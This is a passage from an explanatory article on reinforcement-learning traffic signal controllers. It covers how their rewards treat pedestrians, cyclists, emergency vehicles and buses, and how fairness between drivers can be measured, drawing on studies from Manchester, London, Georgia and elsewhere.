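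Sensors that miss pedestrians also distort a reward designed to give everyone's waiting time the same weight. If they miss 40% of pedestrians but only 5% of cars, a pedestrian's waiting time gets, on average, about 63% of the weight of a car's.

Some adaptive systems that don't use RL already count people. Streetsblog USA's *new traffic signals in london will to give pedestrians the green light* (2018) reported that London planned to install a version of SCOOT that detects how many pedestrians are waiting and adjusts the timing for them. Adelaide is about to try something similar, according to the Government of South Australia's *AI could make your daily commute faster*. At most of the city's crossings, the green walk signal lasts five seconds whether one person is waiting or 30. In the trial, cameras will count the people waiting, and the signal will last longer for larger groups.

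### Bicycles that detectors miss

A wire loop in the road detects metal, and engineers often calibrate it for cars. According to NACTO's *signal detection and actuation*, a guide from an association of American city transportation departments, cyclists whom the loop misses can wait for a car to arrive, get off and press the pedestrian button, or cross illegally. An actuated signal may also end its green just as they approach, because the loop hasn't detected them and restarted the gap timer. The Adelaide trials include cameras that recognize cyclists, whom the existing system can treat as gaps in traffic.

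Newer detectors can miss cyclists too. *Initial findings from Comparison* (koonceportland, 2012), a post on a City of Portland employee's blog, described a two-hour comparison of radar and video detection with 245 cyclists. Among those who rode through on green without slowing, video detected 99.6% and radar 82%. The equipment is old now and this was one site, but an 18% miss rate for moving cyclists would matter to any controller that extends a green for approaching traffic.

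### Thirty rewards at one Manchester junction

Better counts help only if the controller uses them. In 2020, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton added pedestrians to a simulation of a junction in Greater Manchester and trained RL controllers with 30 rewards. Cabrejas Egea worked at VivaCity, whose sensors supplied the data used to calibrate the simulation.

The junction had four arms, six incoming lanes and four crossings. At each decision, the controller could choose a phase for the north–south road, one for the east–west road, or a pedestrian phase that stopped all traffic. It had to respect minimum green and intergreen times but had no maximum green time, so it could extend a phase for the whole run. It observed the current phase, how full each lane was, and whether anyone had pressed the crossing button.

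Every reward had the same basic form,

$$R = a R_v + b R_p, \qquad a + b = 1$$

where $R_v$ measures how well vehicles are doing and $R_p$ does the same for pedestrians. Some versions weighted the two equally, and others gave pedestrians 80% or 95% of the weight. As in the vehicle-only Manchester study, the researchers tested the best of ten controllers for each reward in 100 half-hour runs at each of three traffic levels. The table gives average waits in seconds at the lower two levels for some of the rewards and for the same two conventional methods.

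| Reward or rule | Vehicles, 1,714/hour | Pedestrians | Vehicles, 2,117/hour | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 7.6 | 16.3 | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| Queue length | 7.9 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.8 | 41.1 | 14.7 | 110.3 |
| Waiting time, 95% on pedestrians | 8.3 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 849.5 | 8.6 | 849.5 |
| Delay, 80% on pedestrians | 8.4 | 46.8 | 11.5 | 78.9 |
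| Delay, 95% on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 30.3 |
| Actuated control | 10.6 | 38.4 | 18.7 | 51.6 |
| Longest queue first | 6.9 | 196.1 | 10.0 | 397.2 |

With delay weighted equally, vehicles waited 6.4 seconds and pedestrians about 850. Pedestrians who arrived at random times during a half-hour run and never got a green light would wait about 900 seconds on average before the run ended, so this controller almost never stopped traffic for pedestrians. Their figure is identical at all three traffic levels, which would make sense if the tests reused the same simulated pedestrians and the controller ignored them every time.

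Someone who looked only at the vehicle columns would have picked this controller as the best of the lot at both traffic levels.

### Why equal weights weren't enough

The omission theorem covers people whom the reward leaves out, but here the reward included pedestrians and they still waited longer. Vehicles far outnumbered pedestrians, but their greater weight in the reward probably doesn't explain this. At 1,714 vehicles an hour, about 857 arrive in half an hour. Compared with the controller trained on average speed, the one trained on delay saved each vehicle about 1.2 seconds, or roughly 1,050 seconds in total, but made each pedestrian wait about 833 seconds longer. Two pedestrians in half an hour would have been enough to increase total waiting. Delay also includes slow driving, so this isn't exactly the sum that the controller was minimizing, but the gap is probably too large for that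 to change the conclusion.

One likely cause is the same steep discounting that can leave a lone car at a red light indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a decision every 0.6 seconds, a penalty ten seconds away has about 2% of the weight of an immediate one. The penalty for leaving someone at the curb mostly comes later, so it has little weight compared with the immediate delay from stopping both roads.

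The controller's memory may also have contributed. Its observations covered only the last 12 seconds, so a button press from 15 seconds ago looked the same as one from ten minutes ago, even if the penalty grew as the person waited.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest a third cause, that the reward used delay for vehicles but waiting time for pedestrians. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward based on waiting time used the same measurement for both groups, and pedestrians still waited 110 seconds in the heavier traffic.

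Giving pedestrians more weight usually shortened their waits, but sometimes lengthened them. When the researchers scaled the delay reward by an estimate of demand, raising the pedestrian weight from 80% to 95% increased the average pedestrian wait in the heavier traffic from 122 seconds to 181. With throughput as the reward, going from equal weights to 95% increased that wait from 26 seconds to 131. An engineer who raised the pedestrian weight at a real junction would have to check that pedestrian waits had gone down.

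The reward based on average speed avoided this tuning by scoring vehicles and pedestrians each on a scale from 0 to 1. The vehicle part was average speed as a share of the limit. The pedestrian part was total waiting time as a share of a chosen maximum, capped at 1. The printed formula adds this part to the reward, which would encourage waiting, but the code presumably subtracts it. The maximum still works like a weight, because halving it doubles the penalty for each second of waiting. Once the pedestrian part reaches 1, longer waits add no further penalty.

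The two conventional methods were weak baselines. The actuated rule added 1.5 seconds of green whenever it detected a vehicle, so in busy traffic it rarely reached the pedestrian phase. The longest-queue rule served pedestrians only when more pedestrians were waiting than there were vehicles in any queue. A well-tuned British junction with proper pedestrian settings would have been a harder test.

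### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Most researchers still leave pedestrians out of the reward. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 recent papers that used deep RL to control several junctions, and found only two that included them. Their own reward penalizes the number of delayed people, whether in a car, on a tram or on foot. In seven simulated scenarios from Melbourne, their controller delayed fewer people than the other methods they tried. A city that wanted to use it would face the problem of counting the people in each vehicle and at each curb.

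A different approach is to make long waits very expensive. Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a 750-meter road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with one junction and seven crossings between junctions. They estimated the number of pedestrians from Wi-Fi logs. At a single crossing, the pedestrian part of the penalty is

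$$e^{NW/10}$$

where $N$ is the number of people waiting and $W$ is the longest wait among them, in seconds. One person who has waited 10 seconds adds a penalty of 2.7, and one who has waited a minute adds 403. Vehicles have a similar term. A controller with this reward can't cheaply ignore a lone pedestrian for long, as the Manchester controller did. The researchers limit the total penalty to 100,000, which one person reaches after about 115 seconds and ten people reach after about 12, so beyond that point further waiting again costs nothing.

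At the observed level of demand, this controller saved neither pedestrians nor drivers any time on average compared with the real road's crossings, which have no signals. In simulation, pedestrians waited an average of 2.1 seconds in both cases, while vehicles waited 20.8 seconds with the controller and 20.7 without signals. Waits were longer under fixed-time signals, at 5.9 seconds for pedestrians and 31.3 for vehicles. When demand doubled, the controller saved drivers about five seconds each compared with crossings without signals. It also removed situations in which a driver and a pedestrian had to work out who went first.

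*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also used RL to decide where the crossings on this road should go, and its design has four crossings instead of seven. Pedestrians reach the nearest one in 73 seconds rather than 90, a drop of 18% (the paper reports 23% because it divides by the new time). With learned signals at the new crossings, pedestrians waited 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 under fixed timings, and vehicles waited 9.9 seconds, compared with 28.4.

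In tests on a fixed layout, making the penalty exponential reduced the longest pedestrian wait by 18% and the total pedestrian wait by 15%, compared with multiplying the queue by the longest wait. So protecting the pedestrians who waited longest didn't make the others wait longer on average.

These results are much better for pedestrians than those from most of the Manchester rewards, but this road has eleven pedestrians for every vehicle, so any sensible reward that counts people on foot will favor them. A busy main road with a few pedestrians an hour is a harder case. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors and pedestrians who always obey the signals.

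### Waiting and crossing on red

The simulated pedestrians in Manchester waited 14 minutes at the curb. On a real street, nearly all of them would have crossed on red. Kothuri, Kading and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving Walkability Through Control Strategies at Signalized Intersections* that American engineering guidance links waits of more than 30 seconds with frustration and risky crossing.

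Some cities already time their signals to limit pedestrian waits. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tries to keep its cycles to 90 seconds or less and its average pedestrian delay to 40 seconds or less. The City of Cambridge's *Traffic Signals* explains that fewer people disobey the signals when waits are shorter.

Detection can also affect how pedestrians behave. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluation of Automated Pedestrian Detection at Signalized Intersections* compared video from Los Angeles, Phoenix and Rochester, New York, before and after automatic detectors were added to the existing push buttons. With the detectors, fewer people started crossing against the signal, and there were fewer conflicts with vehicles.

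Crossing on red also makes delay data misleading. If someone gives up and crosses after 40 seconds, a camera records a 40-second wait, even if the signal would have kept them there for two minutes. Making a signal slower can therefore increase the measured wait by less than it should, because more people cross before it changes. A city that measures only pedestrian delay could miss this, so it also needs to count people who cross on red.

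### David Levinson's case that signals favor cars

The transport researcher David Levinson argued in 2018 that signals take time from pedestrians and give it to drivers. In The Conversation's *how traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking*, Levinson estimates that pedestrians spend about 20% of their time waiting at junctions, and gives three main reasons:

- **Long cycles.** They help heavy traffic, but people on foot have to stand longer in the weather and the exhaust.
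- **Push buttons.** A car gets a green automatically, while a pedestrian who presses the button a second too late may have to wait a whole cycle.
- **Green waves.** Engineers time them for driving speed, so someone walking the same route will often meet a red.

Levinson wants signals to count pedestrians automatically, give them a green without a button press, and weight their time at least as heavily as drivers' time. The traffic engineer Peter Furth says in Streetsblog USA's *how engineering standards for cars endanger people crossing the street* (2017) that engineers have standards for measuring drivers' delay but not pedestrians' delay, so they leave pedestrians' delay out when they compare timing plans.

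One objection to automatic walk signals is that they waste time when nobody is waiting to cross. In Levinson's example, a car on a side street needs 6 seconds of green and a pedestrian needs 18 to cross. If every cycle includes the full 18 seconds, traffic on the main road waits 12 extra seconds each time, often for an empty crossing. This is a good argument against automatic signals at quiet crossings, but it is weaker in a busy center, where someone is usually waiting. Reliable pedestrian detection would mostly remove the problem.

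Another reply is that some measures meant for pedestrians make them wait longer. Levinson recommends many more junctions with an all-pedestrian phase, often called a Barnes Dance, in which all traffic stops and people can cross diagonally. When Kothuri and colleagues simulated one at a Portland junction, it increased delay for both pedestrians and vehicles and ranked last of six strategies for each. Pedestrians have to wait for their own phase because they can no longer cross alongside traffic going the same way. But an all-pedestrian phase separates people from turning cars, so a city may still want it where many people cross and safety is the main concern.

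The same simulations support Levinson's complaint about green waves. When the junction stopped coordinating with its neighbors and responded to arriving traffic instead, the average wait to cross the main road fell from 45 seconds to 30, and average vehicle delay fell from 26.6 seconds to 22.8. But drivers on the main road lost time, with trips up to 19% longer in one direction, and people crossing the side street waited 33 seconds instead of 25. So coordination at this junction helped drivers on the main road at the expense of most other people, including other drivers.

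The Manchester delay controller used equal weights, the last of Levinson's demands. A city might reasonably want equal weights, but they did not help anyone cross the road.

### Complaints in Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh's Surtrac plans its signal timings without learning. As the city prepared to expand it, The Pitt News, a student newspaper, interviewed people who walked through junctions that it controlled or soon would. Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling and walking group BikePGH, said pressing the walk button didn't seem to bring the green any sooner and thought the system encouraged jaywalking. A student expected it to lengthen the walk to class. These are only a few people's impressions, but they fit with Surtrac's schedule, which counts only delay to vehicles.

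An upgrade later changed how Surtrac coordinates its green lights with the walk signals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* forecasts 20 to 70% more walk time at each junction, based on preliminary analysis of a few junctions. Waits would fall by a smaller percentage. In a 90-second cycle, raising the walk time from 10 seconds to 17, a 70% increase, cuts the average wait from about 36 seconds to 30. The US Department of Transportation's project page, *Surtrac for the People* (2018), calls the upgrade pedestrian-friendly, but the only gains it reports are the original pilot's cuts in vehicle waiting and emissions.

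### Pedestrian priority in Oregon and Arizona

Kothuri and colleagues also tested a simple rule, without learning, on real streets. When vehicle traffic falls below a threshold, the signal leaves its coordinated plan and responds to whoever arrives. At two of the three sites, the rule ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer costing about $50. The researchers measured the time from the first button press to the walk signal.

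| Site and time of day | Wait before | Wait after |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon, all day | 51 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Mesa, Arizona, 6:30 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 49 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Flagstaff, Arizona, 8:15 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. | 41 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Flagstaff, Arizona, 4:30 to 5:30 p.m. | 19 seconds | 48 seconds |

The Mesa crossing connects a home for elderly people with a grocery store. Waits there fell by more than half during the day, and driving times on the road hardly changed. In the afternoon peak, when traffic was too heavy for the rule to apply, waits stayed at about 50 seconds.

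The researchers think evening waits in Flagstaff increased because the video cameras missed some vehicles and reported others that weren't there, and this explanation is probably right. Chance may also have contributed, because the before and after periods lasted only about a week each, with 73 and 52 button calls in that hour.

The rule is triggered by vehicle traffic, regardless of how many people are waiting to cross. It gives pedestrians priority when drivers don't need the time, so a crowd waiting at rush hour gets none. Kothuri and colleagues suggest using pedestrian numbers or delays as the trigger instead.

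### Crowds at Manly and a crossing in Cambridge

In a trial at Manly, in Sydney, the signals do respond to the number of people. When a ferry arrives, the crowd at one junction near the wharf can grow from a dozen people to more than a thousand within minutes. Thermal cameras estimate its size and send the data to SCATS, which gives longer or more frequent walk signals. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34% drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal. This is the government's own figure, and the announcement doesn't give the number of people counted or the period covered. Some of the drop may reflect the longer green, which leaves fewer people arriving during the flashing red, though that would still be an improvement. A second site, in Parramatta, will test cameras that also detect vehicles and bicycles.

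In Cambridge, England, Starling Technologies tested a crossing with sensors that identify who wants to cross and an algorithm that adjusts the signal for them. The company wanted to shorten pedestrian waits without delaying traffic. UKAuthority's *Greater Cambridge Partnership completes smart crossings trial* reports that Starling paid for the trial and wrote the paper on its results, but gives no figures for waiting time. The software uses deep learning to recognize people and vehicles, which is different from using RL to choose the timings.

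### London's green by default

London has tried changing who gets the green by default. At a normal crossing between junctions, vehicles have a green until a pedestrian presses the button. With Green Person Authority, formerly called "Green Man Authority", pedestrians have the green until detectors pick up an approaching vehicle. The system has to detect vehicles, which signals already do fairly well, but it doesn't have to detect or count pedestrians.

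Transport for London's *Green Person Authority* (2021) describes a trial at 18 crossings. Pedestrians got an average of 56 more minutes of green between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and those using each crossing saved a combined total of about 1.3 hours a day. If 1,000 people use a crossing each day, that is a little under five seconds per person. At the worst site, traffic took 11 seconds longer and buses took 9 seconds longer. General traffic got slightly faster at about half the sites, and the average change was close to zero.

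The proportion of pedestrians obeying the signal rose by 13% on average. Part of this rise would happen without any change in behavior. An extra 56 minutes of green is about 8% of a 12-hour day, so roughly eight more people in every hundred would arrive during a green. Transport for London also expected shorter waits to improve behavior, but this measurement can't separate the two effects.

Like the rule in Mesa, this works best where drivers lose little time. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in the 12 hours gained 60 to 120 minutes of green time for pedestrians, while busier ones gained 10 to 35.

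Drivers and cyclists also ignored signals that made them wait. At some sites, an optional setting returned the signal to green for pedestrians after traffic had flowed for a set time. More drivers ran the red there, perhaps because they thought the signal was broken, and Transport for London turned the setting off. At Bishopsgate, a busy cycling route in the financial district, many more cyclists rode through on red, so the agency switched the whole system off there. It now limits the technique to places with no more than 150 bicycles an hour. The trial didn't measure cyclists' journey times, so it is not known whether they lost time at the other crossings.

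*TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (Ames, 2025) reported that 21 London crossings used the system by March 2025, with 14 more on the way.

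## Emergency vehicles and buses

Delaying one ambulance barely changes the average delay. If 2,000 vehicles an hour use a junction and an ambulance waits 60 seconds at a red light, the average wait rises by 0.03 seconds. But a 60-second wait can matter far more for an ambulance than for any other vehicle. *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) cites research that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% with every minute it goes untreated.

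A reward based on total delay can penalize helping an emergency vehicle. Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies on Smart Corridors*, simulated a fire engine driving through eight junctions in Norcross, Georgia. Early green lights saved it 142 seconds, but trips through one of the side streets took 24 seconds longer, so six drivers there would together lose about as much time as the fire engine gained.

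### How preemption works

Preemption interrupts normal timing to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light. It is usually a fixed rule in the signal equipment rather than a learned one, and it can override any kind of ordinary control.

1. The signal detects the vehicle. Older systems pick up infrared light or sound from a transmitter on the vehicle and need a clear line of sight. Newer ones use GPS, and the Federal Highway Administration describes systems that also take the vehicle's route from the dispatcher's computer.
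2. The vehicle's approach triggers a request, commonly 1,000 feet (about 300 meters) before the junction.
3. The controller ends any conflicting phase. Under the 2026 rules from Caltrans, California's transportation department, it can't shorten the yellow or all-red. It must end any walk signal immediately, and it may cut the time pedestrians normally get to finish crossing.
4. The approach gets a green, which lasts until the vehicle has passed or the request times out.
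5. The controller returns to normal timing. If the junction is part of a green wave, it is now out of step with its neighbors, so the controller lengthens or shortens its cycles until the offset is right again.

A fixed trigger point often comes too late in heavy traffic. At 20 meters per second, a fire engine covers 300 meters in 15 seconds. Roy and colleagues allow 5 seconds to change phase, 4 for the queue to start moving and 2 for each car, so 15 seconds clears only three cars. If the queue reaches back past the trigger point, the fire engine gets stuck before it can request a green light.

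Their alternative rule sends the request $9 + 4n$ seconds ahead, where $n$ is the number of queuing cars. It allows 4 seconds per queuing car because it assumes there are as many moving cars between the queue and the fire engine. With ten cars queuing, it sends the request 49 seconds ahead, when the engine is almost a kilometer away. In the simulated evening peak, the fixed trigger saved the engine 73 seconds compared with no preemption, about half as much as the queue-based rule saved.

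### What recovery costs other traffic

Side-street trips in that simulation averaged 107 seconds without preemption, 130 with the fixed trigger and 131 with the queue-based rule. These averages cover the preemption and the two signal cycles after it. The earlier request therefore delayed side-street drivers hardly any longer than the fixed trigger did, at least at this junction.

Estimates of the delay to other traffic vary. Roy and colleagues cite a New York simulation in which traffic took up to four signal cycles to recover from preemption, and one from Indiana in which a single preemption hardly changed overall travel times. On a simulated grid of 25 junctions with fixed-time signals, Su, Zhong and colleagues found that preemption for one ambulance raised the average travel time of all vehicles by 6 to 11%. Their runs covered only 20 minutes of traffic, so one disruption affected a large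 share of the trips.

The US Department of Transportation (2006) concluded that the effects on traffic are not significant when a city implements preemption well. Frequent requests are harder to handle, because another may arrive before the signals have recovered from the last one. The Federal Highway Administration has also looked at the effect on later responders, since a second fire engine may meet queues that the first one caused. Obenberger notes in *Methodology to Assess Traffic Signal Transition Strategies Employed to Exit Preemption Control* that little is known about which way of returning to the normal plan after preemption works best.

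### When two requests conflict

When vehicles send a signal conflicting requests, the higher-ranked vehicle gets priority. In the MUTCD, the US national manual on signs and signals, *Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals* ranks trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail and buses. The order mostly reflects how hard each vehicle is to stop. In California, a train's request immediately overrides a fire engine's, and a fire engine that arrives during a train's request has to wait until the railroad sequence finishes.

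Two ambulances on different streets have equal priority. California requires equipment that prevents both from preempting the signal at the same time, so one has to wait or cross against a red light.

### Bus priority

Buses usually get priority, which adjusts the normal cycle without interrupting it. The signal may hold a green a little longer for an approaching bus or start the next green early. Under California's rules, priority can change the signal much less than emergency vehicle preemption can.

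| | Preemption | Bus priority |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and all-red | Full length | Full length |
| Walk signal | Ends immediately | Keeps its minimum length |
| Time to finish crossing | May be cut or omitted | Full length |
| How often | Whenever an emergency vehicle needs it | Normally at most every other cycle |

Suppose a bus will arrive 6 seconds after its green is due to end, and the red lasts 50 seconds. Extending the green by 6 seconds saves the bus a 44-second wait, while drivers on the other street wait 6 seconds longer. According to Caltrans' *Transit Signal Priority* (2025), cars traveling with the bus may benefit too, but the extra green time is taken from everyone else. A reward that counts vehicles gives a bus with 50 passengers no more weight than a car, so a controller trained on it would rarely extend the green if several cars were waiting on the other street.

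### Response times on real streets

The field evidence for preemption comes from systems that follow fixed rules. In Denver in 1977 and 1978, firefighters timed typical routes before and after the city installed preemption at 75 junctions. The US Department of Transportation's *In Denver, Colorado emergency vehicle signal preemption reduced response time* (2001) reports that times fell by 14 to 23%, or about 70 seconds. The firefighters knew when the system was on, which could have affected how they drove or recorded their times.

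The City of San José found that its system saved 5 to 7 seconds per junction, after allowing for distance, speed limits and other factors. In simulation, the fixed trigger in Georgia saved 9 seconds per junction, but that figure covers only the evening peak. Where San José's system was fully working, junctions added almost no time to a fire engine's trip, so a learned system would have little to improve there.

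### EMVLight

A city that uses RL for its ordinary signals can leave emergencies to a separate preemption rule, or it can train the policy to handle them. EMVLight takes the second approach. It controls every signal in a network and also chooses the ambulance's route, because changing the signals changes the traffic, and that can change which route is fastest. Each junction keeps an estimate of the ambulance's remaining travel time from there,

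$$E_i = \min_j \,(E_j + T_{ij})$$

where $E_j$ is a neighboring junction's estimate and $T_{ij}$ is the driving time to that neighbor. The ambulance heads for whichever neighbor gives the lowest total.

The reward at junction $i$ depends on where the ambulance is:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the ambulance is approaching } i \\ -0.5\,P_i - 0.5\,F & \text{if } i \text{ is the next junction on its route} \\ -P_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

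$P_i$ is a version of PressLight's pressure, averaged over the incoming lanes. $F$ is how full the road between the two junctions is, from 0 to 1, so the next junction gets a higher reward if it empties that road before the ambulance arrives. The −1 applies every five seconds until the ambulance has passed through, regardless of how many other vehicles are waiting. In the paper's worked example, $P_i$ is 0.31, so an approaching ambulance counts about three times as much as the ordinary congestion at that junction.

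Su, Zhong and colleagues tested EMVLight in SUMO against combinations of other signal controllers, route planners and a rule that gives the ambulance a green wave. These are stronger baselines than the plain max-pressure control used in Traffic-R1's simulated emergencies. The table gives average travel times in seconds for EMVLight and the best alternative in each column.

| Network | Ambulance, best alternative | Ambulance, EMVLight | All vehicles, best alternative | All vehicles, EMVLight |
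|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 48 junctions | 501 | 293 | 855 | 782 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 320 | 195 | 366 | 331 |

Much of the ambulance's gain depends on other drivers pulling aside. In the simulation, the ambulance can drive at full speed whenever they have enough room to do this. On Hangzhou's two-lane roads, they have enough room when the road is no more than 70% full. On the 25-junction grid, EMVLight beat the best alternative by 22 to 26% when some roads had this extra room, but by only 8 to 14% when none did. Real drivers may hesitate or stop in the wrong place, so the smaller gain is probably a better estimate for a crowded street.

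The researchers also tried leaving the ambulance out of part of the reward. When the junction it was approaching received only the ordinary pressure reward, its trip through Hangzhou took 385 seconds, almost twice as long. This is direct evidence, though from a simulation, that a controller that manages traffic well won't necessarily get an ambulance through quickly. Average travel time for all vehicles also rose by about a third, although a reward focused on ordinary traffic should have helped the other drivers. This suggests that the change affected training in other ways too.

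EMVLight handles one ambulance at a time. Su, Zhong and colleagues write that designing a reward for two ambulances meeting at a junction needs both technical and ethical discussion. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025), which presents EMVLight again, still leaves this to future work. A conventional controller at least has a ranking that determines which goes first when a train and a fire engine arrive together.

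### Letting the dispatcher set the urgency

EMVLight fixes the ambulance's importance during training. The method in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) lets a dispatcher change it for each call. Its model, a Decision Transformer, learns from recorded runs which actions tend to lead to which total reward. The dispatcher enters a target total, and the model chooses actions that tend to lead to it.

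On a simulated grid of 16 junctions, an ambulance's trip took 72 seconds with a target of 100, and other vehicles were delayed by an average of 17 seconds. With a target of −400, the trip took 138 seconds and the average delay fell to 5 seconds. The main result was a trip of 89 seconds, compared with 142 seconds under conventional preemption with fixed timings. A city could use a high target for a cardiac arrest and a lower one for a less urgent call, but it would still have to decide which calls justify the extra delay.

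Su, Deng and Sun argue that learning from records avoids the danger of trial and error with real ambulances. But their records came from a simulator, and EMVLight's trial and error also took place in a simulator, so neither put anyone at risk. The simulator Su, Deng and Sun used models traffic as a flow between 75-meter stretches of road and does not include drivers' reactions to a siren.

### Learning only when to ask

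In *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026) use learning only to decide when to request preemption. They use supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, rather than RL. To produce the answers, they simulated the same trip with different request times and searched for the latest one that still gave nearly the fastest trip. Each second, a neural network uses detector data, signal states and the vehicle's distance to estimate how close that time is.

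When choosing between trained models, they counted a second of missing preemption as ten times worse than a second of unnecessary preemption. A city could choose a different ratio, and the tradeoff would still be explicit. If the network never requests preemption, the usual trigger at 1,000 feet still does, so a missed prediction leaves the fire engine no worse off than it would be under conventional preemption.

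| Method, on the same road in Georgia | Fire engine's average speed |
|---|---|
| No preemption | 31.4 mph |
| Fixed trigger | 34.4 mph |
| Queue-based rule | 39.3 mph |
| Learned trigger | 42.5 mph |
| Best request times found by search | 43.4 mph |

The learned trigger also delayed side-street traffic less than the queue-based rule did. The test runs used the same road and time of day as the training runs, so the network would probably need retraining for use elsewhere.

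### After an interruption the policy never met

When preemption ends, the ordinary controller has to clear the traffic that has built up. If a side street with 600 cars an hour has spent an extra minute at red, its queue is ten cars longer than usual. The main-road green may also have lasted longer than any green in the policy's training. A neural network still gives an estimate for each phase, but the estimates may be badly wrong, and the policy could keep the side street waiting even longer.

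An RL controller could also recover quickly, because one that can pick any phase has no fixed cycle to return to and can serve the long queue immediately. EMVLight's results don't show which outcome is more likely for a policy trained without preemption, because EMVLight trained with ambulances in its traffic. A better test would take a policy trained without them, force preemptions at random moments in a simulator, and compare how long the queues take to clear under that policy and under actuated control. If the policy does badly, engineers can add random preemptions to its training or run a fixed plan for a few cycles before handing control back.

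### A separate rule or a learned one

A separate rule is easier to verify because technicians can trigger each kind of request and check that the yellow, all-red and green follow in the right order and that a train's request overrides a fire engine's. The rule still takes work to set up. The Florida Department of Transportation's *FDOT NTCIP Based Emergency Vehicle Preemption* (2025) describes nearly a year of testing and adjusting a pilot, including how far ahead to detect vehicles on each approach.

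Critics usually object that a separate rule controls each junction independently and may send the ambulance into a queue at the next one. The queue-based rule in Georgia shows that engineers can partly fix this without reinforcement learning. But that rule only changes the signals along a given route, while EMVLight can choose a longer route that it can clear, as it did in Hangzhou.

Showing that a learned policy is reliable in rare events is much harder. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, a city would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A simulator can run these trials, but only for situations that someone has thought to model. At a junction with two preemptions a day, collecting 3,000 trials on the street would take about four years, and the city would have to start again if it retrained the policy.

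For now, it therefore looks better to keep the fixed rule as a guarantee and use learning to make requests earlier, as Roy and colleagues do. This gets much of the benefit of planning ahead, and the yellow and all-red intervals and the ranking of requests stay in equipment that technicians can test.

Buses suit a learned policy better than emergency vehicles do, since they come every few minutes and a bad decision usually delays passengers by a minute rather than endangering a life. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, trained a separate RL agent that takes over from the ordinary RL controller when a bus comes within radio range. In a simulation of a junction running at 95% of capacity, the agent cut bus travel time by about 21% with little effect on other traffic. But it was only slightly better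 for buses than actuated control with conventional bus priority, so most of that gain may not require learning.

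## Fairness between road users and between neighborhoods

A city may choose to give buses and ambulances priority, but a controller can also make some ordinary drivers wait far longer than others without anyone having chosen that. At a single junction, drivers on the side street usually wait longest. Over a whole trip, it is the drivers whose route meets the most red lights, and across a city it may be the residents of particular districts. A controller can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another, so each needs its own measurement.

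### One car on the side street

Suppose a car has just arrived at a red light on a side street. Giving it a green light would stop 20 cars on the main road for 10 seconds each, a total delay of 200 vehicle-seconds. Otherwise, the car will wait 120 seconds. A controller that minimizes total delay keeps it waiting, because 120 is less than 200. With two such cars, the delay on the side street would be 240 vehicle-seconds, so the controller would switch the signal.

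A controller that minimizes total delay doesn't count the time a driver has already waited, because no decision can change it. This is true whether the controller plans, like Surtrac, or follows a policy trained by RL. If a driver on a side street has waited 120 seconds and another 20 cars are approaching on the main road, the controller makes the same decision again, and the driver keeps waiting. Researchers call this starvation.

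### How the measures disagree

Besides the longest wait, researchers commonly use four measures of fairness. In each, $w_n$ is the wait of driver $n$ and $N$ is the number of drivers.

- **Variance of delay** is the average squared difference between each driver's wait and the mean.
- **Jain's index**, from computer networking, is $J = (\sum w_n)^2 / (N \sum w_n^2)$. It equals 1 if everyone waits equally long and $1/N$ if one driver does all the waiting.
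- **The Gini index**, familiar from studies of income, is the average gap between two drivers picked at random, divided by twice the average wait. Zero means perfect equality.
- **Max-min fairness** shortens the longest wait as far as possible, then the next longest, and so on.

The table applies some of these to the 21 drivers in the example. In the third plan, the signal switches, but bad timing makes everyone wait an extra minute.

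| Plan | Total wait | Longest wait | Variance | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the main road green | 120 s | 120 s | 653 | 0.05 |
| Switch to the side street | 200 s | 10 s | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Switch, with an extra minute for everyone | 1,460 s | 70 s | 4.5 | 0.999 |

The first plan has the lowest total wait, and the second has the shortest maximum wait. The second and third have the same variance. The third has the highest Jain's index, even though every driver waits longer than under the second. The index depends on the ratios between waits, so adding a minute to every wait raises it by bringing those ratios closer to one. The Gini index has the same weakness. For this reason, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) warn in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* that a high Jain's index isn't necessarily desirable.

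Max-min fairness and the longest wait both favor the second plan here, but they differ when plans tie on the longest wait. If the longest wait is 90 seconds under two plans, but one driver waits that long under one plan and 20 do under the other, only max-min fairness distinguishes the plans.

Some researchers use "equity" to mean counting everyone's delay equally, which is different from making the delays equal. Zhang and colleagues' Melbourne controller, trained by RL to reduce the number of delayed people, is equitable in the first sense. In their off-peak simulation, it had the lowest total delay but not the shortest waits for pedestrians. Its delays averaged 98 seconds per vehicle and 77 per pedestrian, while another learned controller's averaged 156 and 46.

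### Serving the side street without learning

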